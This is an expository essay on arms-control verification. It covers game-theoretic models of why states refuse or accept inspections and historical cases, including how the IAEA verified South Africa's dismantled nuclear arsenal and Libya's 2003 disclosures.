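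The inspected state can also change its mind, expel the inspectors and arm openly. That would be worth 44 to it (−1 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 40), so it will not accept a deal worth less. This leaves at most 56 of the 100 for the monitoring state. If inspections reveal enough to make war worth more than 56 to the monitoring state, no division satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit on openness the security requirement.

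A level of monitoring can meet both requirements only if better detection doesn't help the monitoring state too much in war. If each percentage point above the initial 10 percent adds 0.1 to the value of war, detection can rise to 70 percent before war becomes too tempting, so any level from a little over a third to 70 percent supports a deal. If each point adds 0.5, the limit is 22 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, and the two states cannot make a deal even though both would prefer one.

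If monitoring revealed nothing militarily useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would expose a cheater at once, so the monitoring state could respond just as it would have without a deal. On this view, a strong temptation to cheat rules out arms control only when the necessary monitoring is dangerous to the state being monitored.

The danger of inspections depends on what the agreement limits and on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors could check the first ban at a few large plants. To check the second, they would have to visit many military bases, because weapons work needs little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing. The same inspections would also be more dangerous for some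 states than for others, because a country with a free press and privately owned factories has fewer secrets to lose than one where the army runs the factories.

An international agency might ease the problem by telling other governments only whether a state is complying. But the inspected state has to believe that the agency will keep everything else secret and that no foreign spies have joined its staff.

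In the model, a state without a deal keeps arming, so the model most directly explains why a state that would otherwise accept limits rejects them. It applies less directly to a state that has already given up its weapons, but the same fear of exposure can keep that state closed, as Coe and Vaynman argue happened in Iraq.

### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) did not provide for inspections, which seemed unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Britain's Admiralty expected to hear about a new one before long. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but governments thought these hardly mattered.

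Land and air forces were harder to monitor from outside. Conscription could enlarge an army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped. Allied officials had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused.

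Britain stayed closed mainly to hide military weakness, not cheating. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far some stocks of war material had run down, a shortage that was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and French inspectors would have seen how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. The United States similarly worried that Japanese inspectors would learn the state of its defences in the Philippines.

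Both sides in the Cold War recognised the trade-off early. In a 1951 study, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. It compared what each side might gain from collateral information, meaning what an inspector learns beyond whether the state is complying.

The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles are a closer test, because the two sides first failed to agree and then succeeded. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would learn too much about stealth technology, radar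 and manufacturing.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to a single production plant. American engineers devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also reconsidered their position, concluding that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to expose but not dangerous. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 included intrusive inspections, although both sides knew the inspections could miss some violations.

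In these cases, officials gave the reasons that the theory predicts, often in private papers where they had little reason to pretend. The cases do not show how often the trade-off decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied, including Iraq's, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since rivals may also have wanted superiority or faced opposition to a treaty at home.

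### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

A compliant state may also keep inspectors out because an accurate report would show that it is unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, assume that inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little, yet find that an unarmed state may still prefer to leave others guessing.

In one model, a strong state does not know whether a weak one has advanced weapons. The strong state's leader may be a dove who never wants to attack, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who would attack an unarmed state but not an armed one. Suppose an opportunist would gain 2 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 18 by attacking an armed one. A 10 percent chance that the weak state has weapons is then enough to deter the opportunist. This doubt protects an unarmed state without it having to build weapons. If inspectors proved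 that it was unarmed, it would lose this protection and have more reason to build them.

Silence conceals that a state is unarmed only if some armed states stay silent too. If every armed state revealed its weapons to deter attack, silence would show that a state was unarmed, a result known as unravelling. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, armed states may stay silent because there is a small chance that the weak state's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot verify intentions, so a leader who displays an arsenal might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

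The model has one outcome in which the weak state always reveals its military position and another in which it never does. For some parameter values there is also a third, in which the strong state can send a tough message that amounts to demanding inspections. Opportunists send it because they need to know whether the weak state is armed. Hawks and doves have already decided what to do, so they send a conciliatory message to avoid giving the weak state a reason to arm. The weak state can therefore infer from a demand for inspections that it faces an opportunist, who would attack if inspectors found nothing.

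Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, point out a weakness in relying on doubt. If doubt makes weapons unnecessary, a rival may conclude that the state has not built any, and the doubt disappears. They compare a game in which the rival can see whether a state has armed with one in which it cannot. In both games, some states want nuclear weapons for their own sake and others only for protection. The rival can attack, offer to pay the state to disarm, or do nothing.

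Benson and Wen divide combinations of costs and benefits into six regions. Ambiguity reduces both arming and the risk of war in only one of them, and even there it benefits everyone only under further conditions. The weapon has to be worth more in a war than the combined cost of building it and being attacked, and merely possessing it has to be worth even more. They suggest that India may have met these conditions before its 1998 nuclear tests. In three other regions, inspections can leave both sides better off than ambiguity, and the reverse never happens. Inspections also make the rival more willing to offer something in return for disarmament, because it can check that the disarmament has happened.

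They conclude that inspections do better in most circumstances. But the circumstances represented by a diagram's regions are not equally common, so counting the regions does not show how often real states would benefit from inspections.

The two models reach different conclusions mainly because their assumptions about the strong state differ. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist gains by attacking a state that turns out to be unarmed, so proof of disarmament is dangerous for the weak state. Benson and Wen's rival cares only about the weapons and would lose by attacking an unarmed state, so the same proof reassures it. A weak state may not know which kind of strong state it faces.

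In *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser model a state whose rival must rely on imperfect intelligence if the state refuses inspectors. The rival wants to destroy any bomb but would rather leave an innocent state alone. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) extends the model so that only the rival knows how accurate its intelligence is, and a state that is building a bomb can try to disrupt that intelligence.

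In this model, a state accepts inspections only if its loss from them would be below a threshold. Above the threshold it refuses, and then builds a bomb with some probability. The threshold can be low. It is about 0.04 in one worked example, where a bomb that nobody attacks is worth 1 to the state and being left alone without a bomb is worth 0.7.

Biran and colleagues find no case in which worse intelligence makes a state less likely to build a bomb, whereas greater ambiguity has that effect in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Better disruption technology harms the state that owns it, because the rival becomes readier to attack. In the worst outcome, a state refuses inspections but builds no bomb. The rival's intelligence is correct, but the rival does not trust it and attacks anyway. Jelnov and colleagues find the same possibility in the original model, where the rival is more aggressive when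 its intelligence is less accurate.

### Why some technologies are easier to open

The risk of collateral information varies between technologies as well as between rivals. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so in 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, systematically compared how the two uses overlap in different technologies.

Military uses are easier to distinguish from civilian ones for some technologies than for others. Warships look different from cargo ships, but an enrichment plant looks much the same whether its uranium is for power stations or bombs. Vaynman and Volpe consider physical appearance, methods of production, patterns of deployment and the time needed to convert civilian equipment to military use. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need closer access to detect a violation.

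The other difference is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. Widespread use makes it more dangerous to let inspectors in. An inspector who examines one kind of drone may learn the weaknesses of others that share its parts, or see unrelated equipment at the same base. A visit to a civilian factory might reveal trade secrets, or how many weapons the country could produce in a war.

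Vaynman and Volpe applied these distinctions to 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Extent of use | Cases | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with several possible ways to check them |
| Hard to distinguish | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections |
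| Easy to distinguish | Widespread | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Widespread | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

States may accept intrusive nuclear inspections because inspectors at a power station can learn a good deal about a country's ability to build a bomb but little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that they had no secret bomb programme, since it would then have less reason to attack.

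Space weapons became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft as technology advanced. Early satellites did few things, and intelligence agencies could tell what most of them were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for satellite inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a satisfactory way to prove that it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems.

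The classification fits the broad pattern, but the evidence is uneven. Only two cases involve uses that are both narrow and easy to distinguish. States reached no agreement in three of the six cases where the uses were narrow but hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other factors made limits unattractive anyway in two of those three, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception in the worst category, though states adopted it without effective verification. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into that category too.

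Vaynman and Volpe also explain one important case differently from Coe and Vaynman. The two superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but in the early 1970s they limited long-range missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise changes in the rockets themselves. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same facilities, but it later placed the missiles in underground silos, where analysts could tell them apart from space rockets. Surveillance improved over the same years, so this comparison cannot show which change mattered more.

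### What a refusal tells an observer

Grossman's buyer can safely assume that an unlabelled box is empty. A government that reasoned the same way about closed states would wrongly accuse many compliant ones of cheating. How strongly a refusal suggests cheating depends on how many compliant states would refuse the same request.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is cheating, and every violator refuses inspection. If only 5 percent of compliant states would also refuse, a refusal raises the observer's estimate to 90 percent. If half of them would refuse, the estimate rises to 46 percent. If 90 percent would refuse, it rises only to 32 percent, so the observer learns almost nothing from a refusal.

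How much a state wants a bomb also affects how likely it is to build one if it refuses inspection. Biran and colleagues give two examples that differ only in how satisfied the state would be without a bomb. If being left alone without one is worth 70 percent as much as having one unchallenged, a state that refuses inspection builds a bomb 44 percent of the time. If it is worth only 30 percent as much, the state builds one 77 percent of the time.

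The location of a requested inspection can help an observer estimate how many compliant states would refuse it. A civilian enrichment plant contains few unrelated military secrets, so a refusal there is more suspicious than one at an air base or a leader's home. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to sensitive places such as presidential palaces and the offices of Saddam Hussein's security service, which is what a ruler afraid of a coup would do. But a violator might hide weapons in those same places, so a plausible innocent reason for refusing does not show that the state is compliant.

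A fully compliant state also has good reason to keep out inspectors from a government that is trying to overthrow it. Its refusal is then weak evidence of cheating, although that government may disagree.

An observer can learn more from a less intrusive inspection, because compliant states have less reason to refuse it. American engineers designed a sensor for the INF Treaty that revealed one fact about each missile and concealed the rest. If half of all compliant states would refuse a full inspection but only 5 percent would refuse such a device, refusing the device is much stronger evidence of cheating than refusing the inspection. That holds only if the device could expose a violator, because a violator would accept a test it expected to pass.

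## How did South Africa show that its bombs were gone?

South Africa took its nuclear bombs apart in secret and invited international inspectors only afterwards, so they never saw a complete one. They had to use uranium, paperwork and scrap to work out how many bombs there had been and whether any were left.

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, and in November his government decided to stop producing nuclear weapons. It had six complete devices, one of them suitable only for an underground test, and a uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. On 26 February 1990 de Klerk gave written orders to dismantle them all and melt down the uranium. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, would take the bombs apart, and the uranium would go back to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), which had enriched it in a pilot plant that closed the same month.

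De Klerk also appointed a retired nuclear physicist, Wynand Mouton, to audit the work. According to Barletta and Ellington (1999) in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Armscor could either destroy half of every bomb first, which would disable the whole arsenal quickly, or dismantle one complete bomb at a time. De Klerk chose the slower method, which left South Africa with a deterrent until the last bomb was gone. Mouton thought it would also give the engineers time to get used to the idea.

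South Africa began dismantling its bombs in July 1990 and had essentially finished by the end of June 1991, shortly before it joined the NPT on 10 July. Armscor sent the uranium back to the AEC at night. According to a 1994 history from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, soldiers guarded the road at first, but Armscor withdrew them when local people started asking questions. The last uranium arrived on the night of 5 September, and the safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. South Africa's October declaration listed the uranium but did not mention the bombs.

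### Why the government waited to disclose

Waldo Stumpf, the AEC's chief executive, chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling. Stumpf (1995) said the government had carefully considered announcing the former programme when it joined the treaty. He argued that it had no duty to do so because the treaty applies only from the date a state joins, and because the IAEA's members had asked about nuclear material and facilities, not about projects that had ended.

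According to the Institute for Science and International Security, he said he had kept quiet because the government feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq and because South Africa's internal political strife made an admission difficult. The first reason is plausible because South African officials had watched the IAEA demolish buildings in Iraq and supervise the destruction of equipment worth millions of dollars, as Kelley (2020) recalls in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*. Most of the inspectors who examined the South African weapons programme in 1993 had worked in Iraq, and they expected the South Africans to lie to them. Both sides were tense for a day or two before they began to trust each other.

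The government was complying with the treaty and was entitled to keep quiet, but its silence damaged its credibility and contributed to suspicion that it was cheating. Press leaks revealed the stock of weapon-grade uranium. In late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that would soon govern, charged that officials might have hidden some of it from the IAEA. An American government report in January 1993 raised "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*.

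On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, and the next day he told parliament about the bombs. Two IAEA inspectors who were in the country on other business visited the main weapons sites the day after the speech.

### Reconstructing the uranium output

The IAEA had been inspecting South Africa's declared material since November 1991. By September 1993 it had sent 22 missions, about one a month, and carried out more than 150 inspections at individual sites. The hard part was establishing how much material the pilot plant had ever produced. One of the "apparent discrepancies" of 1992 had arisen there.

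Most of the difficulty came from the poorly measured leftovers. Stumpf explains that they filled more than 270 cylinders and together held far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did.

As a simplified example, suppose the plant made only 400 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 90 percent, and its leftovers contained 0.4 percent uranium-235. It would have processed about 115 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 0.71 percent uranium-235. The product would contain 360 kilograms of uranium-235 and the leftovers about 460. If the leftovers really contained only 0.35 percent, about 57 kilograms of uranium-235 would be unaccounted for, which is more than a South African bomb contained. An error of 0.05 percentage points in measuring the leftovers could therefore make it look as if South Africa had hidden enough uranium for a bomb, or conceal that it had.

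The inspectors also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, given the way its operators had run it. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the plant could have made about 60 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Operators first withdrew highly enriched uranium in January 1978 and the plant closed twelve years later, so an outsider might have expected about 720 kilograms. The institute puts the actual output of uranium enriched above 80 percent at about 400 kilograms. Without the plant's records, the difference could have looked like enough uranium for almost six more bombs.

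The plant's history explains much of the gap. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, and operations stopped until April 1980. Operators withdrew no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. For seven months in 1986 they made low-enriched fuel for the Koeberg power station, and at other times they made fuel for the research reactor. Chemical reactions inside the equipment also consumed some of the uranium, and the AEC gave inspectors technical reports on these losses.

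Inspectors needed the plant's daily operating records to check this history. The AEC had kept 15 years of them, which the inspection team's head called a lucky breach of the rules in the PNNL recollections. One inspector used the records and a hand calculator to reconstruct the plant's operations. South Africa would not let the archive leave the country, but it supplied several thousand copies and some original pages. Forensic agencies from several countries, including the FBI, tested the samples and independently arrived at the correct dates.

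The operators' personal quirks also convinced the inspector who had done the calculations. He came to recognise them in the records and thought nobody could have faked them. This was only an impression, but a forger would have had to imitate those quirks across 15 years of records while keeping the figures consistent with how the plant worked.

### Tracing the bombs

The inspectors could also follow the uranium after it left the plant. The AEC had recorded what it sent to Armscor, and Armscor had recorded what it removed from the bombs. Armscor's records were unusually precise because its staff had weighed the material to a tenth of a gram whenever they took it out of the vault or put it back. The inspectors compared the two sets of records and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium the AEC had supplied for weapons had come back and was under safeguards.

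Each completed weapon also had a logbook listing its parts by number. Armscor had kept some important components, including electronics, and inspectors matched the numbers on these to the logbooks and to handwritten lists from the dismantling. Because the papers were in Afrikaans, the team's head brought a Norwegian colleague who could understand it. They spent about four days in a vault, cross-checking documents.

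Armscor had no dismantling records for the test device or the early experimental models. Neither organisation had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme used, because officials had regarded it as ordinary metal. Missing records for highly enriched uranium would have been more serious, since a bomb of the South African type cannot explode without an enriched core.

The IAEA is not supposed to spread weapons knowledge, and its inspectors came from many countries, so they could not freely examine the bomb designs. Kelley was the agency's only employee with a nuclear weapons clearance from his own government, so he conducted the interviews that involved design details. He then gave the director general a summary without those details. Colleagues without clearance examined buildings, equipment and materials that did not reveal the designs.

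South Africa gave the team a list of sites connected with the programme, and the team added others. The government granted every request. At one firing range, inspectors unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium, which might have suggested an undeclared experiment. They found that the source was a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium and had contaminated one with the other. With less access, they might not have been able to resolve the false alarm.

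South Africa's two test shafts in the Kalahari were 216 and 385 metres deep. The IAEA and the government agreed to treat a shaft as useless once restoring it would be harder or more expensive than digging a new one. In July 1993 workers filled both shafts with sand and reinforced concrete plugs while inspectors watched.

### What "reasonable to conclude" means

In 1993 the IAEA used the phrase "reasonable to conclude" in two findings about South Africa's pilot plant. One concerned the plant's uranium balance. The other was that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. Both findings allowed for the normal uncertainty in old plant records. The inspectors found no gap too large for ordinary errors to explain, which is weaker than finding that no material was missing.

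The IAEA worded some of its other findings even more cautiously. It said it had no information suggesting that undeclared facilities existed, and no indication that substantial amounts of natural or depleted uranium were unaccounted for. The records for this uranium were missing, so finding no sign of a discrepancy was weak evidence that there was none.

The findings were more persuasive together than separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 30 percent chance that South Africa has hidden a bomb core, and that each of three checks has a 50 percent chance of missing it: the uranium balance, the estimate of production capacity and the audit of transfers. If the checks are independent and never raise a false alarm, the chance that all three would miss a hidden core is one in eight, and three clean results lower the observer's estimate from 30 percent to about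 5 percent.

But the first two checks relied on the AEC's operating records, so a good forgery might have defeated both. If they count as a single check, one hidden core in four would go undetected, and the suspicion falls only to about 10 percent. The forensic tests were valuable because they made such a forgery less likely.

Some of the work took much longer. The IAEA had given less priority to the discrepancy at the larger enrichment plant, which was designed to make low-enriched fuel. Inspectors had to estimate how much uranium was in thousands of waste drums on a hillside inhabited by cobras. Kelley writes that measuring some of the highly enriched waste took until 2012, but he regards this as an accounting problem rather than a sign that the weapons programme might return.

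The IAEA drew the broader conclusion only in its statement for 2010, where it reported "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" in South Africa and 57 other states, as Heinonen notes in the Belfer Center chapter.

### The effect of destroying records

South Africa had good reasons to destroy its bomb designs. They could have helped another country or a terrorist group, and getting rid of them made it harder for a later government to restart the programme. The IAEA team itself recommended destroying the remaining drawings, photographs and revealing components. It asked South Africa to keep the archive for three months in case questions arose, and then to destroy that too. The team's head recalled burning large truckloads of papers in the desert.

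Inspectors had checked the papers burned in the desert beforehand, so those papers had already served their purpose as evidence. Inspectors never saw the papers destroyed in the week before de Klerk's speech, and an outsider cannot tell whether a missing file contained a bomb drawing or evidence of an eighth bomb. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is that evidence should not be destroyed before anyone has had the chance to analyse it thoroughly.

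South Africa's destruction of records did less damage than [Iraq's destruction of its records](#), mainly because South Africa's records of enriched uranium survived.

Historians have lost more than inspectors did, because inspectors could account for the uranium without resolving disputes about the programme's history. De Klerk and the IAEA date the decision to build a deterrent to 1974, while Stumpf says the programme was officially peaceful until about 1977. Accounts also differ on why Armscor took until 1987 to finish its first fully approved bomb. The IAEA's 1993 report attributes the delay largely to rigorous safety and engineering tests. Kelley writes that a trial in about 1982 revealed a serious safety defect, and that other histories have ignored or covered up the resulting gap.

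The IAEA then lost much of its evidence. It had withheld the detailed findings from its member states, partly because outsiders had directed so much of its work in Iraq. As a result, no other organisation had a copy. By 2004 staff could find almost none of the daily records and photographs from the 1993 visits. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

### What openness cost South Africa

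South Africa had already given up its bombs when it invited inspectors to its weapons sites. Giving them up was a large sacrifice, but it did not result from openness, because the government would have made it even if it had never admitted anything. The bombs had also become less useful, since the Cold War was ending and South Africa, Angola and Cuba had agreed in December 1988 that Cuban troops would leave Angola. Inspectors who confirmed that the bombs were gone were therefore not exposing South Africa to an obvious attacker.

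The government also withheld some information. It agreed with the IAEA in advance that inspectors would not investigate foreign suppliers, since people and companies in South Africa could have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions. Inspectors also would not ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs, because the answers might have revealed conventional military secrets. Kelley says that both subjects occasionally came up in private conversation anyway. The AEC did reveal how its enrichment process worked, but the process had little commercial future. The larger plant closed in 1995 because it could not compete in an oversupplied market.

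South Africa kept its enriched uranium. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* puts the stock at between 100 and 1,000 kilograms, a wide range because the exact amount is confidential. In *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade*, Cirincione (2004) objected that South Africa had given the figures to the IAEA but not to the public, and argued that questions would remain until it published them. Other governments and the public therefore have to trust the IAEA's accounting.

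To be open, the government had to admit to a secret it had kept from its own citizens, give up any remaining benefit from ambiguity, and spend nearly two years answering questions about old paperwork. Stumpf complained that foreign pressure during the inquiry was often unnecessary and might have derailed it in other circumstances. South Africa also went beyond its legal duty by giving the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any site linked to the former programme, and to ask for access to others case by case. Stumpf summarised the policy as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". The invitation would make it riskier to restart the programme, because withdrawing it would attract attention.

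### Would a state hiding a bomb have offered the same access?

While de Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, was president, the CIA predicted in *South Africa* that the country might cheat by joining the NPT but setting aside some of its highly enriched uranium to keep the option of a bomb. The CIA also expected South Africa to drag out the negotiations over safeguards. New members had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, as the CIA noted in *South Africa* (1991) when the country joined, but South Africa did so in less than ten weeks.

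Signing quickly was only weak evidence of compliance, because a government that had hidden a bomb core could have signed just as quickly. The invitation to visit any site was not decisive either. South Africa had adopted its policy of full transparency before it joined the treaty, and for the next 20 months it concealed the entire history of its weapons programme. A state with a large secret was thus willing to make the offer, although this secret was legal and its discovery would have done the state less harm than the discovery of a hidden bomb.

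An open invitation to inspectors puts a violator at risk only if they know where to look. Building 5000, where scientists had tested the behaviour of a bomb's uranium core, stood in an isolated valley at the AEC's main research site. South Africa had no duty to declare it. The IAEA learned of it from Western intelligence, asked to see it, and got in. But outside intelligence was patchy, and documents obtained by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that American agencies had failed to penetrate the programme's secrecy. A bomb core is small, and a government that kept one in an ordinary military store might well have expected that nobody would ask to see that building.

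The operating records are better evidence. A violator that handed over 15 years of them would have let inspectors detect missing uranium without having to find it. It could plausibly have claimed that the records no longer existed, because the AEC was not supposed to have kept them. In the illustrative model from earlier, a violator stays closed if its chance of exposure is above 27 percent. Nobody can calculate the real chance, but handing over the records must have raised it considerably, while a compliant state had much less to fear from them.

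De Klerk's disclosure in March 1993 gave inspectors another test, because they could now compare a quantity of uranium that had lacked an official explanation with a specific number of bombs. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that each bomb contained about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so seven would need 385 kilograms, close to its estimate of 400 for the plant's total output. The remaining 15 kilograms would not be enough for another bomb of the same design. These are rounded estimates from a single research group, so the close match is only suggestive. The IAEA could make the same comparison with the real figures.

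The disclosure was not entirely voluntary, since journalists, the ANC and the inspectors were already close to the truth. This makes the admission weaker evidence of good faith, but doesn't affect the evidence from the records and bomb parts, which inspectors could check whatever the government's motives were.

South Africa's circumstances also made a hidden bomb less likely. Das (2022), in *Role of moral foundations in the nuclear disarmament of South Africa*, lists the usual explanations for its disarmament, including the end of the Soviet threat, isolation over apartheid and American pressure. The end of the Soviet threat gave the government a reason to stop wanting the bomb, rather than just pretend to give it up. The government also expected to lose power, so to keep a bomb secret it would have had to hide it from its successors as well as the IAEA, or trust the ANC to continue the deception.

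A state hiding a bomb would probably have offered less. It could have signed the treaty, declared most of its uranium and issued a general invitation, but it would have had good reason to withhold the old production records. The case also roughly fits Helfstein's conditions of high suspicion and moderate punishment. But South Africa is a favourable example, because the threat had receded, the records had survived by luck, and most of the country's critics wanted the transition to succeed.

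International inspectors did not verify the end of South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons programmes as they had verified the end of its nuclear programme. South Africa ended its chemical programme before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, but its biological programme violated a convention that it had ratified in 1975. In 1993 it had no equivalent of the IAEA to invite, because the biological convention had no inspectorate and the chemical convention's inspectorate did not begin work until 1997. The lack of inspections therefore does not necessarily mean that South Africa opened up only where it had complied.

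## What did Libya prove in 2003, and what did it gain?

Libya confessed to violating its safeguards agreement. The agreement had been in force since July 1980, but until the end of 2003 Libya imported nuclear material and did nuclear work without telling the IAEA. On 19 December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

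Libya's confession established that it had cheated, but other governments still had to judge whether it had stopped and whether it had admitted everything. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, said that a country that had run an undeclared programme needed "maximum transparency and maximum cooperation", according to UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog report chief hails Libyan cooperation* (2004).

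### What Libya opened

On 29 December Libya gave the IAEA a four-page history of the programme. It had bought nearly all its technology abroad, much of it from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's effort to build a bomb. Libya planned to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride at high speed to separate the isotopes. It had partly assembled three small groups of centrifuges and ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model. Components for these began arriving in large numbers in December 2002, but the rotating parts never came. The network had also sent Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

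The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) lists twelve locations connected with the programme, including two centrifuge sites, a machine shop, a uranium store and several places where Libya had kept a portable plant for converting uranium into other chemical forms. The list also includes the Tajura research centre, which was not secret because Libya had declared its reactor. IAEA weapons experts also visited missile factories, universities and a pumping station. They chose several of these sites by studying what Libya had declared about its missiles.

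Libya also promised to act as if an Additional Protocol were already in force. Libya signed the protocol in March 2004, but it did not take effect until August 2006. A government with something to hide could have used the delay to keep inspectors away from sites that ordinary safeguards did not cover.

### Why shipping equipment away is stronger than showing it

Between late January and early March 2004, Libya let the United States remove all its centrifuges, their components and related sensitive equipment, along with the conversion plant, weapon documents and uranium hexafluoride. IAEA inspectors inventoried the sensitive items and supervised their removal, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. ElBaradei had wanted the IAEA to do the nuclear verification alone, but American officials insisted on a major role for their own experts and Britain's.

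A state that only shows its equipment to inspectors still has it when they leave. If it ships the equipment abroad, it has to replace it before it can resume work on a bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb is worth 20 to a state, finishing one with its existing equipment would cost 3, and starting again without that equipment would cost 10. With the rewards and penalties used in the earlier model, inspectors would need a detection rate of about 62 percent to deter the state while it has the equipment, but only about 38 percent once the equipment is gone.

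A violator also loses more from removal than a state that has really given up its weapons program. Libya had no nuclear power stations to fuel, so it had little use for centrifuges unless it still wanted a bomb. If it had secretly meant to continue, it would have lost equipment it had paid for. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Pauly (2025) puts the price of the 10,000-centrifuge plant at $100 million to $200 million. Removal would distinguish the two less clearly in a country that enriches uranium for its own reactors, because even a compliant government there would lose something valuable.

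The shipments made it easier to check whether Libya had kept anything back, though they could not rule it out. IAEA experts could examine the equipment in the United States and compare it with what Libya and its suppliers said had been sold.

### Checking the story against other people's records

Inspectors in South Africa had 15 years of operating records. Libya often could not produce documents to support its short history, but its suppliers had their own records.

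Libya said it had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate between 1978 and 1981, which matched the producers' documents. Libyan workers spent months rearranging the drums so that inspectors could reach them, and in July 2004 the inspectors counted 6,367, the number Libya had declared. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004) describes how they tested 160 randomly chosen drums with instruments, then weighed and sampled another 23. All the weights matched Libya's figures.

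Each drum held about 250 kilograms of uranium. On the simplified figures used earlier for South Africa's enrichment plant, one South African bomb required about 16 tonnes of natural uranium, or 64 drums. If Libya had emptied 64 drums and refilled them with something else, a random test of 160 drums would, by this rough calculation, have had about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of them. The producers' documents provided a check against Libya having more drums elsewhere.

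The IAEA also questioned governments, companies and members of Khan's network. Officials in the supplier state confirmed that Libya had received two advanced centrifuges in September 2000, and investigators confirmed that the network had arranged parts for 10,000 more.

Inspectors in Libya found traces of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, on centrifuge equipment and on the floor of a test site. The traces raised the possibility that Libya had lied when it said it had never put nuclear material into a centrifuge. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya* notes that the evidence suggested the parts were already contaminated when they arrived. At least one casing had been in service in the supplier state until 1987, and most of the traces resembled uranium from that country. But the IAEA could not be sure until that country let it take samples there, so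 Libya could not clear itself through its own cooperation alone.

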